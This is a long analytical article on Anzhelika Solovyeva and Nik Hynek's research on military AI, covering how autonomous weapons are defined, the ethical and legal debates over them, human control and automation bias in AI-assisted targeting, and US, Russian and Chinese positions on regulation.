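# Anzhelika Solovyeva on Military AI and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons

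## Solovyeva's work and her definition of an autonomous weapon

Anzhelika Solovyeva is a security studies scholar in Prague who writes about military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), arms control and Russia's approach to military technology. Since at least 2018, she and her colleague Nik Hynek have studied what an autonomous weapon is and why campaigners have failed to get such weapons banned. Roughly, an autonomous weapon is one that finds and attacks a target after a person has switched it on, without anyone approving the particular strike. Governments, campaigners and scholars disagree about almost every detail of a more precise definition.

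Solovyeva now publishes as Angelika Suchanová, but her work on autonomous weapons appeared under her earlier name. According to Charles University's staff page, *Mgr. Angelika Suchanová, Ph.D*, she is assistant professor and deputy head of the Department of Security Studies, and has been an associate editor of *AI & Society* since 2025. The journal had already published two of her articles on autonomous weapons. She also leads one of the core teams in a national project to adapt a large language model to the needs of Czech society. Hynek is a professor in the same department and runs the university's research centre on the "human-machine nexus".

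Solovyeva and Hynek's joint work begins with a 2018 article that sorts the dispute over autonomous weapons into six dilemmas. In 2020 they published a book, *The Logic of Humanitarian Arms Control and Disarmament*, and a short encyclopedia entry, *Autonomous Weapon Systems (AWS)*. They followed these with a 2021 article on how power operates in the regulation of these weapons and a 2023 article on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that has sought a ban since its public launch in 2013. Solovyeva's own book, *Technology in Russian Strategic Culture*, published in 2024, covers the nineteenth century to the present. In the university's list of her publications, all the work on autonomous weapons is co-written with Hynek, and her solo work is about Russia.

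Hynek and Solovyeva's book *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* came out between the two later articles and brings together most of this work. The university dates it to 2022 and the publisher, Routledge, to 2023. The first part has three chapters on military change, which cover AI as a revolution in military affairs, AI inside larger "composite" systems, and a comparison of the United States, Russia and China. The second part has three chapters on autonomous weapons, whose subjects closely match those of the articles: the dilemmas, the Campaign, and power in regulation.

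### The kill chain, the loop and the Geneva talks

Military writers call the steps of an attack the kill chain. Solovyeva and Hynek use a short version with three steps: detecting, tracking and engaging a target. A machine can do some of these steps and leave the rest to a person, so calling a weapon autonomous means little without saying which steps the machine performs.

Related terms describe the human's role. A human "in the loop" has to act before the weapon fires, as the remote pilot of an armed drone does. A human "on the loop" supervises a weapon that can fire by itself and can stop it. The usual example is the crew of a missile defence battery in automatic mode. If nobody can do either, the human is "out of the loop".

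States argue about these matters in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on arms that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. One of its protocols bans blinding lasers. In 2013 its members told their chairperson to convene experts on autonomous weapons, and a standing Group of Governmental Experts followed in 2016. Tan (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the group was still discussing draft text in 2025, including how to define an autonomous weapon.

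### From the 2018 definition to the 2023 one

In *Going Beyond the "Killer Robots" Debate*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2018) define a true autonomous weapon strictly, as one that operates without human control or supervision in open, changing, unstructured surroundings and makes its own decisions about targets and force. It could be used for attack or defence. It runs on AI, possibly including machine learning, so its behaviour may change with experience. They put "lethal" in brackets throughout because such a weapon might attack vehicles and structures as well as people.

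The authors accepted that no weapon in service met that description. Missile defence batteries did not qualify because they are fixed in place, work within tight limits of time and setting, and fire mainly at objects. People still decide where and when to use them and can interrupt them. The authors borrowed a comparison from the literature that describes such systems as extensions of electric fences.

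In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) give a shorter definition: an autonomous weapon is one that can "select" a human target, "decide" to engage it, and carry out the attack without a human interface. Unlike the 2018 definition, it does not mention offensive use or unstructured surroundings, and it requires the target to be human. A machine that hunted empty tanks across open country would meet only the 2018 definition.

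The authors' treatment of human supervision also changed, though less openly. In 2018 they excluded existing systems from the category partly because a person could choose where and when to use them. In 2023 their best example of a weapon at the far end of the scale is one that a soldier has to activate, and they expect an operator to stay in or at least on the loop. The later definition is easier to satisfy on this point and probably more realistic, but it means the two articles describe slightly different kinds of weapon.

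Solovyeva and Hynek put "select" and "decide" in quotation marks because they do not believe that current AI makes independent decisions. They argue that a computer runs the software people install on it, and that its behaviour comes from the developers. They illustrate "select" with an old image-recognition experiment. Researchers trained a system on 50 photographs of terrain with tanks and 50 without, then tested it on 100 new ones, and it reportedly did better than expected. For Solovyeva and Hynek, "selecting" means only that a machine applies a distinction that people trained it to draw.

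### Seven weapons on two axes

The 2023 article distinguishes autonomous weapons from related weapons by classifying them along two axes. The first is the weapon's role in the kill chain. At the low end, it only supports a human attacker; further up, it can complete an attack on objects, which the authors call "non-lethal engagement"; at the top, it can complete an attack on people. The second axis is the complexity of the weapon's behaviour. Scripted autonomy follows a plan fixed in advance, either in software or in a purely mechanical trigger. More complex behaviour relies on situational awareness, adaptation and learning, which AI makes possible. The authors define autonomous weapons as those that can complete attacks on people and whose behaviour is of this AI-enabled kind. They offer the scheme as an aid to thinking and accept that one weapon can appear in several places on it.

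An anti-personnel landmine sits close to that corner. It kills without an operator at the moment of the explosion, so it ranks high on the first axis, "with reservations". But a person chose where to lay it, and its only sensor is a pressure plate. The authors regard this as the crudest kind of script, and on the second axis the mine is about as far from AI as a weapon can be.

The MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone, is nearly the reverse case, because it is sophisticated but low on the first axis. It can fly itself to a set of coordinates, but a human operator watching a screen makes the final decision on when to fire and at what. Planned AI software for recognising objects would move the Reaper along the second axis without changing its role in the kill chain. The authors emphasise this because press coverage tends to treat every military use of AI as a step towards killer robots.

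Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys itself in the attack, can circle for hours until it detects an enemy radar and then dive into it without an operator's approval. Solovyeva and Hynek still class it as scripted, because people set its parameters and choose its search area beforehand, and as non-lethal, because its makers built it to hit radars. They put Patriot, the American missile defence system, in the same category because it is stationary, runs pre-programmed actions and fires at incoming missiles, and its crew can override it.

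"Non-lethal" is an odd word for either of them, because it describes the intended target and not the effect, and a radar station may well have people inside. The authors face the same difficulty with anti-aircraft systems such as the Russian S-300, which they move up to the category of potentially lethal engagement when the target aircraft has a pilot.

The SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea, is the hardest of the scripted weapons to classify. It treats any person it detects in the zone as a target, which puts it at the top of the first axis, and the authors call it the most significant precursor of autonomous weapons. Some sources say it can recognise patterns and voices, while others describe simpler movement detectors and thermal imaging that lock on to human-sized shapes. The authors consider it scripted mainly because nobody may enter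 the zone, so the gun does not have to distinguish one person from another. Its automatic mode is also optional, and soldiers watch through cameras.

Only two of the seven weapons are both on the AI side of the scale and able to kill, and the evidence for both is poor. The Russian arms maker Kalashnikov has presented a fire control module that would use neural networks to find targets, distinguish people from machines, rank the targets and open fire, while avoiding anyone unarmed. It would reportedly keep learning in use. These claims come from the manufacturer and the press, and Solovyeva and Hynek advise caution, noting that software still had difficulty distinguishing a man with a rifle from a man with a walking stick. The autonomy of the Turkish attack drone Kargu-2 is disputed. A UN panel reported in 2021 that such drones in Libya "were programmed to attack targets without requiring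 data connectivity" with an operator. The maker, STM, denies that the drone can strike autonomously and insists that a human stays in the loop. It is hard to establish afterwards which mode a drone was in. Solovyeva and Hynek add that manufacturers have reasons both to understate autonomy, to avoid criticism, and to overstate it, to win customers.

### What the Red Cross and the Pentagon count

The two best-known official definitions are much wider. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, includes any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), sensors pick up heat, shape, weight, movement or a radar signal, software or hardware matches the reading to a general "target profile", and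 the match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, where or when. The weapon does not have to use AI, so the definition covers mines as well as certain loitering munitions and the close-in guns that defend ships. It does not cover weapons that are autonomous only in navigation, or software that only advises a commander.

The US definition looks almost the same. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the department had changed the 2012 wording only by dropping "human" before "operator". Weapons under live supervision also count as autonomous. The directive does not cover mines, and it treats a homing missile that a pilot has aimed as semi-autonomous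 because a person picked the target.

The line between the two US categories depends on what counts as a person selecting the target. An operator may choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general type of tank is too broad. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether a human has still selected them. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, criticizes the US definitions because many existing weapons meet several of them, depending on which mode they are switched to.

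The table compares the three definitions. Neither the ICRC nor the Pentagon has published a ruling on all seven weapons, so several entries are inferences from their definitions and the facts above.

| Weapon | Place in the 2023 scheme | Solovyeva and Hynek | ICRC | US Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Attacks people, scripted | No | Yes | Outside the directive |
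| MQ-9 Reaper | Support only | No | No | No, an operator picks the target |
| Harpy | Attacks objects, scripted | No | Yes | Arguably yes |
| Patriot | Attacks objects, scripted | No | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, in automatic mode |
| SGR-A1 | Attacks people, scripted | No, a precursor | Yes, in automatic mode | Yes, in automatic mode |
| Kalashnikov module | Attacks people, AI | Yes, if it works as reported | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
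| Kargu-2 | Attacks people, AI | Yes, if it can strike unaided | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

Four of the seven weapons have a different status in Solovyeva and Hynek's column than in the ICRC's. For the ICRC, autonomous weapons have been in use for years. Solovyeva and Hynek place them "in a space of ambiguity" between secret research and sales material.

### Can a weapon without AI select a target?

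Solovyeva and Hynek grant that mines, homing missiles and the SGR-A1 can all kill with no person directly involved in the attack. They argue that weapons with AI differ only in that they can themselves "decide" to kill, that is, "select" their targets.

Their account of Harpy is hard to reconcile with this. They write that it "can select a target based on radar signals", without quotation marks around "select", and then classify it as scripted. Harpy does seem to select its target. If an area holds three radars, the people who launched Harpy don't know which one it will hit, because that depends on which signal its sensors pick up. The Pentagon defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which Harpy does. Although people chose the area and the parameters, people would also decide where to switch on the Kalashnikov module.

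Perhaps "select" should mean something narrower: applying a distinction that the machine learned from examples, as in the tank photographs. Harpy and a neural network do differ in this way, but the difference is in where the rule came from. Once training ends and nobody alters the network, it applies its rule as mechanically as Harpy applies an engineer's. The authors also can't easily rely on this difference, since they agree with McFarland, a legal scholar they cite, that the line between "automated" and "autonomous" systems is artificial.

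Learning matters for other reasons. It widens the range of things a weapon could be set to look for, since no engineer can write out by hand a rule for telling a fighter from a farmer. It also makes the weapon harder to predict. In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the ICRC's adviser Neil Davison describes machine learning in weapons as "unpredictability by design" and says the problem is worst when the system keeps learning after launch. These are good reasons to treat AI weapons as a separate problem, but they don't show that older weapons select no targets.

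The authors' case for excluding weapons without AI is strongest for the landmine. A pressure plate compares no candidates and identifies nothing, so one can fairly deny that it selects anyone. Their case is weakest for the SGR-A1, which in automatic mode picks out a human being and can fire. On an ordinary reading, that meets the full 2023 definition without any AI. The authors exclude it by citing its script and the closed zone around it, but the closed zone is a test from 2018 that is missing from the 2023 wording. The 2023 definition works as a decision to reserve the term for AI-driven weapons aimed at people, but it fails on the authors' own examples as an account of which machines can select a target.

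## Six disputes over autonomous weapons and the place of human control

### The method of the 2018 article

In the article that contains their 2018 definition, Solovyeva and Hynek sort the literature on autonomous weapons into six dilemmas: unpredictable performance, the removal of humans from the decision to kill, the reduction of the enemy to an object, soldiers working beside machines, strategy, and law. For each dilemma, they present the case against deploying the weapons and the counterarguments. They compare arguments rather than the people who make them, and decline to take a side or dispute the arguments they collect.

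The same writer can therefore be cited on both sides. Solovyeva's survey uses a single page by the legal scholar McFarland to support the critics' point that a machine acts on whatever its programmers knew when they wrote the software, and the defenders' point that its behaviour comes from people. Both points draw on the same fact, which is easy to miss when the positions are presented as rival camps.

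The drawback is that the authors do not weigh the arguments against each other. They treat the hope that robots might end war altogether the same way as the observation that software has bugs. They are also less neutral in the closing remarks, where they complain of alarmist language and of "fantasizing about the 'killer robots'". But that complaint is about how campaigners argue, and it leaves open whether the weapons are acceptable.

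### Can anyone predict what the weapon will do?

Solovyeva and Hynek begin with unpredictability because several of the other disputes depend on it. The critics' case starts from a choice between two kinds of software. One kind, a rigid program, does only what its programmers foresaw, and nobody can foresee a whole battle. It has to pick out the facts that matter, which people do easily but computers, according to this literature, do badly. It also has to match its model of the world to its sensor data, when dust, darkness or an explosion may have just changed the scene. Such a program can therefore do something terrible even when it runs as written.

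Learning software avoids some of this because it can change its own rules in use. But nobody can predict with confidence what it will learn or how it will behave somewhere new. Critics' fears range from a weapon that overwrites its instructions on the laws of war to a "robot revolution", though their argument doesn't depend on the revolution. Better software weakens the complaint about common sense, but designers still have to choose between adaptability and predictability, because the more a weapon adapts, the less they can predict from the code they wrote.

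Other problems affect both kinds. Teams write programs with millions of lines of code that no single member fully knows, and some bugs, which hackers can exploit, appear only in rare conditions. Michael Schmitt, a military lawyer who defends the legality of autonomous weapons, grants that an enemy might seize one and turn it on friendly troops or civilians. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who wants a ban, says machines make decisions in nanoseconds, while humans need at least hundreds of milliseconds. Sharkey also argues that when two hostile systems meet, each running software unknown to the other side, the result is "scientifically impossible to predict". Testing can't settle this because the enemy's software won't be available to test against.

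The defenders reply that the alternatives are unpredictable too. Weapons have malfunctioned since the catapult, militants have hacked human-piloted drones, and soldiers panic, tire and ignore orders. The defenders also argue that a machine's behavior always originates with people. McFarland describes building an AI system as software development, in which the computer runs what someone installed and its apparent choices are ones the programmer made earlier. The philosopher Michael Robillard adds that autonomy only lengthens the time between the human decision and its effect. Commanders also give these weapons orders and limits, as they do soldiers.

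The comparison with soldiers is fair but incomplete. A frightened soldier's mistakes are limited to that soldier, while a software flaw is present in every copy of the weapon and could cause failures across a whole fleet on the same day. Machines could therefore err less often than people and still produce the worst single failure. The authorship reply doesn't answer the critics, because it addresses only where the behaviour came from and they asked whether anyone can foresee it.

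### Mercy, dignity and precision

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that killing without human reason, judgement and compassion is wrong in itself and should be illegal. The laws of war are incomplete and need interpretation. A soldier may have to tell a fighter from a civilian who carries a gun, or notice that someone is trying to surrender. A soldier can also refuse an unlawful order. The roboticist Ronald Arkin answers that people have a dismal record in battle. Fear, anger and the wish for revenge lead to war crimes, and a machine without them could behave better and could also report abuses by either side. Arkin thinks this may even create a moral duty to use autonomous weapons.

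The two positions conflict over mercy. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objects that a soldier's capacity for mercy makes no difference where the soldier shows none. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, reports a reply from Christof Heyns, a former UN rapporteur on unlawful killings, that a human may or may not feel compassion but a machine certainly won't. Some who argue for the weapons even count the loss of mercy as a gain, because hesitation can prolong a war. Better data could not settle this dispute, because anyone who believes that a person facing death deserves at least a chance of mercy has a reason to reject the machine even if it kills fewer people.

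The third dilemma concerns how the weapon treats its victims. Sharkey warns of "a factory of death", in which general rules written in advance replace any decision about the particular person. Perišić cites scholars who compare the weapon to a mousetrap, which kills whatever has certain characteristics. Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that artillery and buried bombs already kill people nobody has looked at, and that death by machine gun is no more dignified. Perišić accepts that dignity is vague, and notes that most critics of the dignity argument don't deny that an autonomous weapon could violate dignity, but doubt that this is enough to justify a total ban.

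In both disputes, the defenders' strongest argument is that more precise weapons will spare bystanders. This is an empirical claim, and early experience with AI in targeting doesn't support it. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the first American experiments with AI-assisted targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This doesn't prove that the software caused the rise, since the number or type of strikes may also have changed. The software also didn't fire any weapons. Still, those who claim that AI saves civilians should be able to cite a case where it did.

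### Soldiers, strategy and law

The fourth dilemma is about the soldiers who would fight beside the machines. The philosopher Robert Sparrow warns that a government may start a war expecting robots to finish it, then have to send people when the robots fail. Commanders may risk soldiers' lives to recover a machine worth from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and soldiers may risk their own for a robot they have come to treat as a comrade. Arkin and others reply that robots can take over the most dangerous tasks, which should reduce deaths and trauma, and that human soldiers sometimes shoot their own side when they are tired and frightened.

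A case that Perišić mentions complicates both positions. During the 2003 Iraq War, an American Patriot missile battery was involved in a friendly-fire incident, which Perišić cites as an example of operators who could not properly manage a weapon with autonomous functions. The failure arose from the interaction between the operators and the machine, so neither side can blame only one of them.

On strategy, Sparrow and Sharkey fear an accidental war, in which opposing systems react to each other before anyone can intervene. Critics also expect rivals to copy the weapons, and weaker enemies to turn to terrorism because they can't hurt an army of machines. Defenders argue that machines that follow their programs would give leaders firmer control in a crisis. They add that one soldier could direct a large robot force, and that an autonomous weapon doesn't need a radio link that an enemy can jam.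 The argument about firmer control is weak because it assumes that both sides' machines will behave as expected, which is what the dispute over unpredictability is about.

Both sides also expect autonomous weapons to make it easier to win public support for war, since fewer soldiers would die. Critics say this lowers the threshold for war, while supporters argue that it removes "democratic resistance" to a necessary deployment. Whether that is a benefit depends on how often voters are right to resist.

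The legal dispute is mainly about two rules. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. Critics doubt that a program can make the value judgements these rules require. They also point out that states must review new weapons for legality, but someone could change the software minutes after an inspection.

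Schmitt replies that lawyers should judge each weapon and each use separately. The rule against unnecessary suffering, for instance, concerns what a weapon does to its victim, whether or not the weapon is autonomous. His argument is a good answer to the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful by nature, but it doesn't help much with judging a particular weapon, because a reviewer would still have to predict how that weapon will behave. Arkin thinks machines may one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

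The critics' other legal objection is the responsibility gap. If an autonomous weapon does what would be a war crime, those who might be blamed include the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander and the government. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to punish soldiers for the acts of a machine they barely control, and pointless to punish the machine, which can't suffer. Birnbacher answers that responsibility lies "unconditionally" with the people who programmed and deployed it. This goes further than McFarland's point about software, which covers who made the machine but not who must answer for what it does.

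### What authorship proves

In 2018 the authorship argument was one side's case, but by 2023 Solovyeva and Hynek had adopted much of it. They write that McFarland argued "convincingly" that a machine's behaviour originates in its developers' minds, which is why they put "select" and "decide" in quotation marks. This view also supports their case against comparisons with *The Terminator*. Yet they "do not counter the argument for banning lethal machine autonomy" or question the Campaign's ethical goals. These positions are consistent, because one can think that people are behind everything a weapon does and also that people should not build it.

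The same article also states that programmers set the initial parameters but learning algorithms define the outputs, which fits badly with the authorship argument. If so, the behaviour starts in the developers' minds, but the developers may not have conceived much of what follows.

Writing a program doesn't guarantee being able to predict what it will do. Chess programmers can't say what their program will play next, and they usually lose to it. A trained neural network is even harder for its developers to predict. They choose the examples and the goal, and training then produces a mass of numerical settings that nobody wrote. They can measure how often the network errs in tests, but they can't look up what it will do in a scene that nobody tested.

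Authorship doesn't provide a way to stop the weapon either. The developer isn't present when it fires, and the commander may be out of contact. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes military systems that may operate without communications and act faster than a commander can intervene. The defenders list independence from a radio link as a strategic advantage, but it also means that nobody can call the weapon back.

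Assigning responsibility for the harm is even harder. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists four kinds of responsibility gap that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In gaps of moral and public accountability, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In a gap of active responsibility, nobody was in a position to prevent it. All four gaps may remain when a developer wrote part of the code years earlier and could not have foreseen the strike. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make the state liable. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), Crootof proposed them because no individual acts with the intent that criminal law requires.

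Authorship rules out the excuse that no human has to answer because the machine decided. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, states that belong to the CCW agree that accountability cannot pass to machines. But that principle doesn't identify which person is responsible. Solovyeva and Hynek are right to use authorship against science fiction, but Birnbacher can't use it to close the responsibility gap without a further rule, such as Crootof's, that determines who pays or stands trial.

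### What would make human control meaningful?

Many governments and scholars want to prevent the gap by keeping people in real control of the weapon. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (2025). The standard philosophical account, by Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, has two conditions. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the reasons that matter to people, such as the presence of civilians. "Tracing" means that one can follow the outcome back to a person who understood what the system could do. Tracing is much more demanding than authorship, because every weapon has an author but there may be nobody who understood how it would behave in a given town on a given day.

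Scholars disagree about when in an attack humans must exercise control. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* summarises Heather Roff and Richard Moyes as requiring someone to deliberate about each engagement. Merel Ekelhof finds that control is spread over the whole targeting process rather than concentrated at the trigger. Perišić argues that human input at the programming stage is not enough and that a person must always be able to approve or reject the target. Perišić adds that this person needs time to think, training, good information and a clear mind, and must bear responsibility for the decision. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate human judgment", which Perišić considers vague enough to mean different things in different operations.

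*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) objects that deploying autonomous systems and then limiting them to satisfy a control requirement seems paradoxical, and proposes speaking of human command instead. The paradox is real where a weapon's value lies in its speed, since a missile defence crew with a few seconds to act can't deliberate about each incoming missile. It is much weaker for an attack on people in a building, where a few more minutes of checking may be only a small disadvantage. Perišić expects definitions of control to vary with the weapon and its use, which seems more workable than one standard for all cases.

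### How people oversee AI-assisted targeting

An operator's right to reject a target protects nobody if the operator approves whatever the computer proposes. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automated advice "automation bias". Recent evidence suggests that it varies considerably with the person and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks similar to their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent.

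The best military evidence comes from a small experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a target identification task. The cadets made a first judgement, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They showed less automation bias than a comparison group of 702 members of the public in nine countries. The result suggests that training reduces this bias, although the researchers caution that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also volunteers answering a 12-minute survey, in conditions very different from those of a wartime headquarters. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure and complexity may make oversight "more formal than meaningful".

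More accurate software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Distrusting software can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

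The 2026 war against Iran has made oversight an urgent question. American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps identify targets. It supported human decisions and was not an autonomous weapon under Solovyeva and Hynek's definition or the wider official ones. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, a unit of 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq War that needed more than 2,000 staff. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

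A strike on that first day, 28 February, hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, traces the error to a military record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its review. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists the review's reported findings: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Until the Pentagon publishes the review, outsiders cannot say how much the software contributed, and an outdated record could also have misled a targeting team that used no AI.

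The reports suggest that a human decision-maker is a weak safeguard when the checking behind the decision is poor. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, which makes meaningful control harder. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, thinks that whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

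Responsibility can also become unclear while people remain formally in charge. In a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that pairing people with AI spreads moral agency so thinly that it obscures who is responsible. Schwarz borrows the term "agency laundering" for this. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes the opposite problem, a "moral crumple zone", in which the operator nearest the machine takes the blame for failures that the wider organisation produced. An analyst who had a minute to approve a target from an outdated file could easily be blamed in this way.

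## Great-power competition and power over regulation

The Maven software that American forces used against Iran helped people choose targets but did not fire at them. Armed forces want AI for many purposes besides firing weapons, and Hynek and Solovyeva devote the first half of *Militarizing Artificial Intelligence* to this wider change.

### Is military AI a revolution?

Hynek and Solovyeva treat AI as an umbrella term for techniques such as machine learning, computer vision and the merging of data from many sensors. Armed forces can apply these to weapons, but also to battlefield networks, intelligence, logistics and war games. They call the combined change the "AI-RMA", where RMA stands for "revolution in military affairs". Most of the literature defines such a revolution as a paradigm shift in how armed forces fight. It does not change the nature of war, which is still organised violence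 for political ends, with all its confusion and chance.

Scholars agree that technology alone cannot produce a revolution, but they disagree on how much it contributes. One school identifies a revolution by the combination of new technology, new ways of operating and a reorganised force. This view grew out of Soviet writing of the 1970s and 1980s about "military-technical revolutions". Another school considers technology a minor factor. The historians Williamson Murray and MacGregor Knox think it is rarely decisive, and reserve the term "military revolution" for upheavals that remake the state and society as well as the army.

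It is also unclear how to recognise a revolution. The historian Clifford Rogers judges by how easily the forces that took part in it defeat those that did not. Eliot Cohen, a scholar of strategy, asks whether forces, battles and outcomes look fundamentally different. Hynek and Solovyeva add that few people study failed or incomplete revolutions, so it is easy to see a revolution where there is none.

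Maven partly meets the first school's test, because it reportedly let a small unit do the work of a far larger targeting cell, which is a change in organisation as well as technology. The war against Iran is a poor case for Rogers's test, however, because the United States was far stronger than Iran before it had the software.

### A race for AI and a race for autonomous weapons

In the book, Hynek and Solovyeva describe autonomous weapons as "multi-layered composite systems", in which gradual and revolutionary change interact. Kalashnikov, for example, says its fire control module will fit all of the company's combat modules. An existing gun could therefore stay much as it is while new software changes what the operator has to do.

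Solovyeva and Hynek argue in the 2023 article that if AI is a component, a country can compete hard for it without building autonomous weapons. They give examples from all three great powers in which the software informs a person and applies no force. In the American F-35 fighter, algorithms combine scattered intelligence into a single picture for the pilot. China plans decision aids for its nuclear submarines, to help commanding officers think and reduce their mental burden. Russia has tested a control system with elements of AI that connects air defence batteries to early warning radars and recommends when to use weapons.

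Bylina, a Russian electronic warfare system, goes further. According to press reports, it will recognise enemy radios, radars and satellites, choose how to suppress each one, and give orders to jamming stations without human help. The authors count this as a non-lethal use of force.

Solovyeva and Hynek claim only that a race for military AI is not necessarily a race for autonomous weapons, and a few examples are enough to establish that. They did not count programmes or compare budgets, so the examples can't show how much of the race is for such weapons. The components can also change roles. The Kalashnikov module reportedly assists an operator in one mode and opens fire by itself in another. Planned recognition software for the Reaper drone would help find targets if a government later removed the need for an operator's approval. Solovyeva and Hynek accept in a footnote that weapons may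 move along their scale as software improves and that different systems share the same enabling technologies. A government could therefore acquire most of the technology for an autonomous weapon without deciding to build one.

### What the three powers buy and what they propose

*Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) compares what China, Russia and the United States were developing with what their delegates said in Geneva. It uses the Red Cross's wider definition, so it includes some weapons that Solovyeva and Hynek exclude.

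In 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to preserve American military dominance as China and Russia modernised their forces. It relied on AI, robotics and autonomous systems. Bode and colleagues describe the United States as the largest spender on technologies associated with autonomous weapons, and cite one research programme worth more than $2 billion. American delegates were at first fairly open to discussing the risks, but later emphasised the benefits and opposed a ban. They called "appropriate" human judgement "a flexible term" and offered the Phalanx and Aegis defence systems, already in service, as models of how people and machines should work together. Bode and colleagues see this as an attempt to influence the global debate without restricting American weapons development.

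China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but its 2018 position paper counts a weapon as autonomous only if it is lethal, operates without human control for the whole task, cannot be stopped, kills regardless of conditions or targets, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon with an off switch, and it is hard to see why any army would want a weapon it could not stop. Bode and colleagues think China's main concern is that a more advanced rival, above all the United States, could use autonomous weapons to dominate. Meanwhile, China has developed loitering munitions that can reportedly fly autonomously and locate targets.

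Russia opposes any new rules. Its delegates have called existing law "sufficient" and the discussion "premature", because they consider autonomous weapons a matter for the future. Yet they have also cited systems already in use when praising the precision of autonomy. In 2018 Russia proposed to define fully autonomous weapons as those that work "without any participation of an operator". Under a strict reading, this would exclude even the Kalashnikov module, because a person has to switch it on. Solovyeva and Hynek argue that leading developers avoid pressure and keep their options open by exploiting the difference between the killer robots the Campaign describes and real weapons programmes.

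The American, Russian and Chinese governments all prefer definitions or standards that do not restrict their current projects. China's position is therefore closer to the other two than its apparent support for a ban suggests.

### Strategic culture and Russian technology

In her solo work, Solovyeva asks whether Russia has its own way of thinking about military technology. She uses the concept of strategic culture, roughly the shared beliefs and habits that influence how a country prepares for and uses force. In her doctoral dissertation, *The Construction of Warfare Technology in Russian Military Thinking*, Solovyeva (2022) traces innovation over 150 years using Russian archives and interviews with experts. She develops a model of how culture affects innovation and applies it to three cases, beginning with the introduction of breech-loading rifles. She also covers nuclear weapons, precision-guided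 weapons, and asymmetric strategies, in which a country avoids matching a stronger rival weapon for weapon. Her 2024 book covers a similar span of Russian history.

This approach fits Solovyeva's book with Hynek. Its first chapter cites the military scholar Dmitry Adamsky's view that strategic culture is the decisive context for a country's military revolutions. On this view, two countries could obtain the same AI and use it differently.

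Russia's position on regulation is a difficult test for such an account. Bode and colleagues explain it partly by the Russian leadership's view of the country as a great power, which is close to a cultural explanation. But they also list India, Israel and the United States as opponents of new measures, and a shared interest in developing the weapons would explain the position of all four countries.

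Culture may be more useful for explaining why Russia's leadership kept presenting the country as an AI power despite its army's poor performance in battle. Bode and colleagues report that in the first year of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian army had trouble using even ordinary drones efficiently, and that observers described its use of AI and autonomous features as minimal. In September 2022 the defence ministry nevertheless announced a new AI department, whose head claimed that almost all of Russia's high-precision weapons contained AI. Industrial weakness can explain the army's performance, but not these continued claims. A simpler explanation than culture could be that governments exaggerate when they are at war.

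### Four kinds of power

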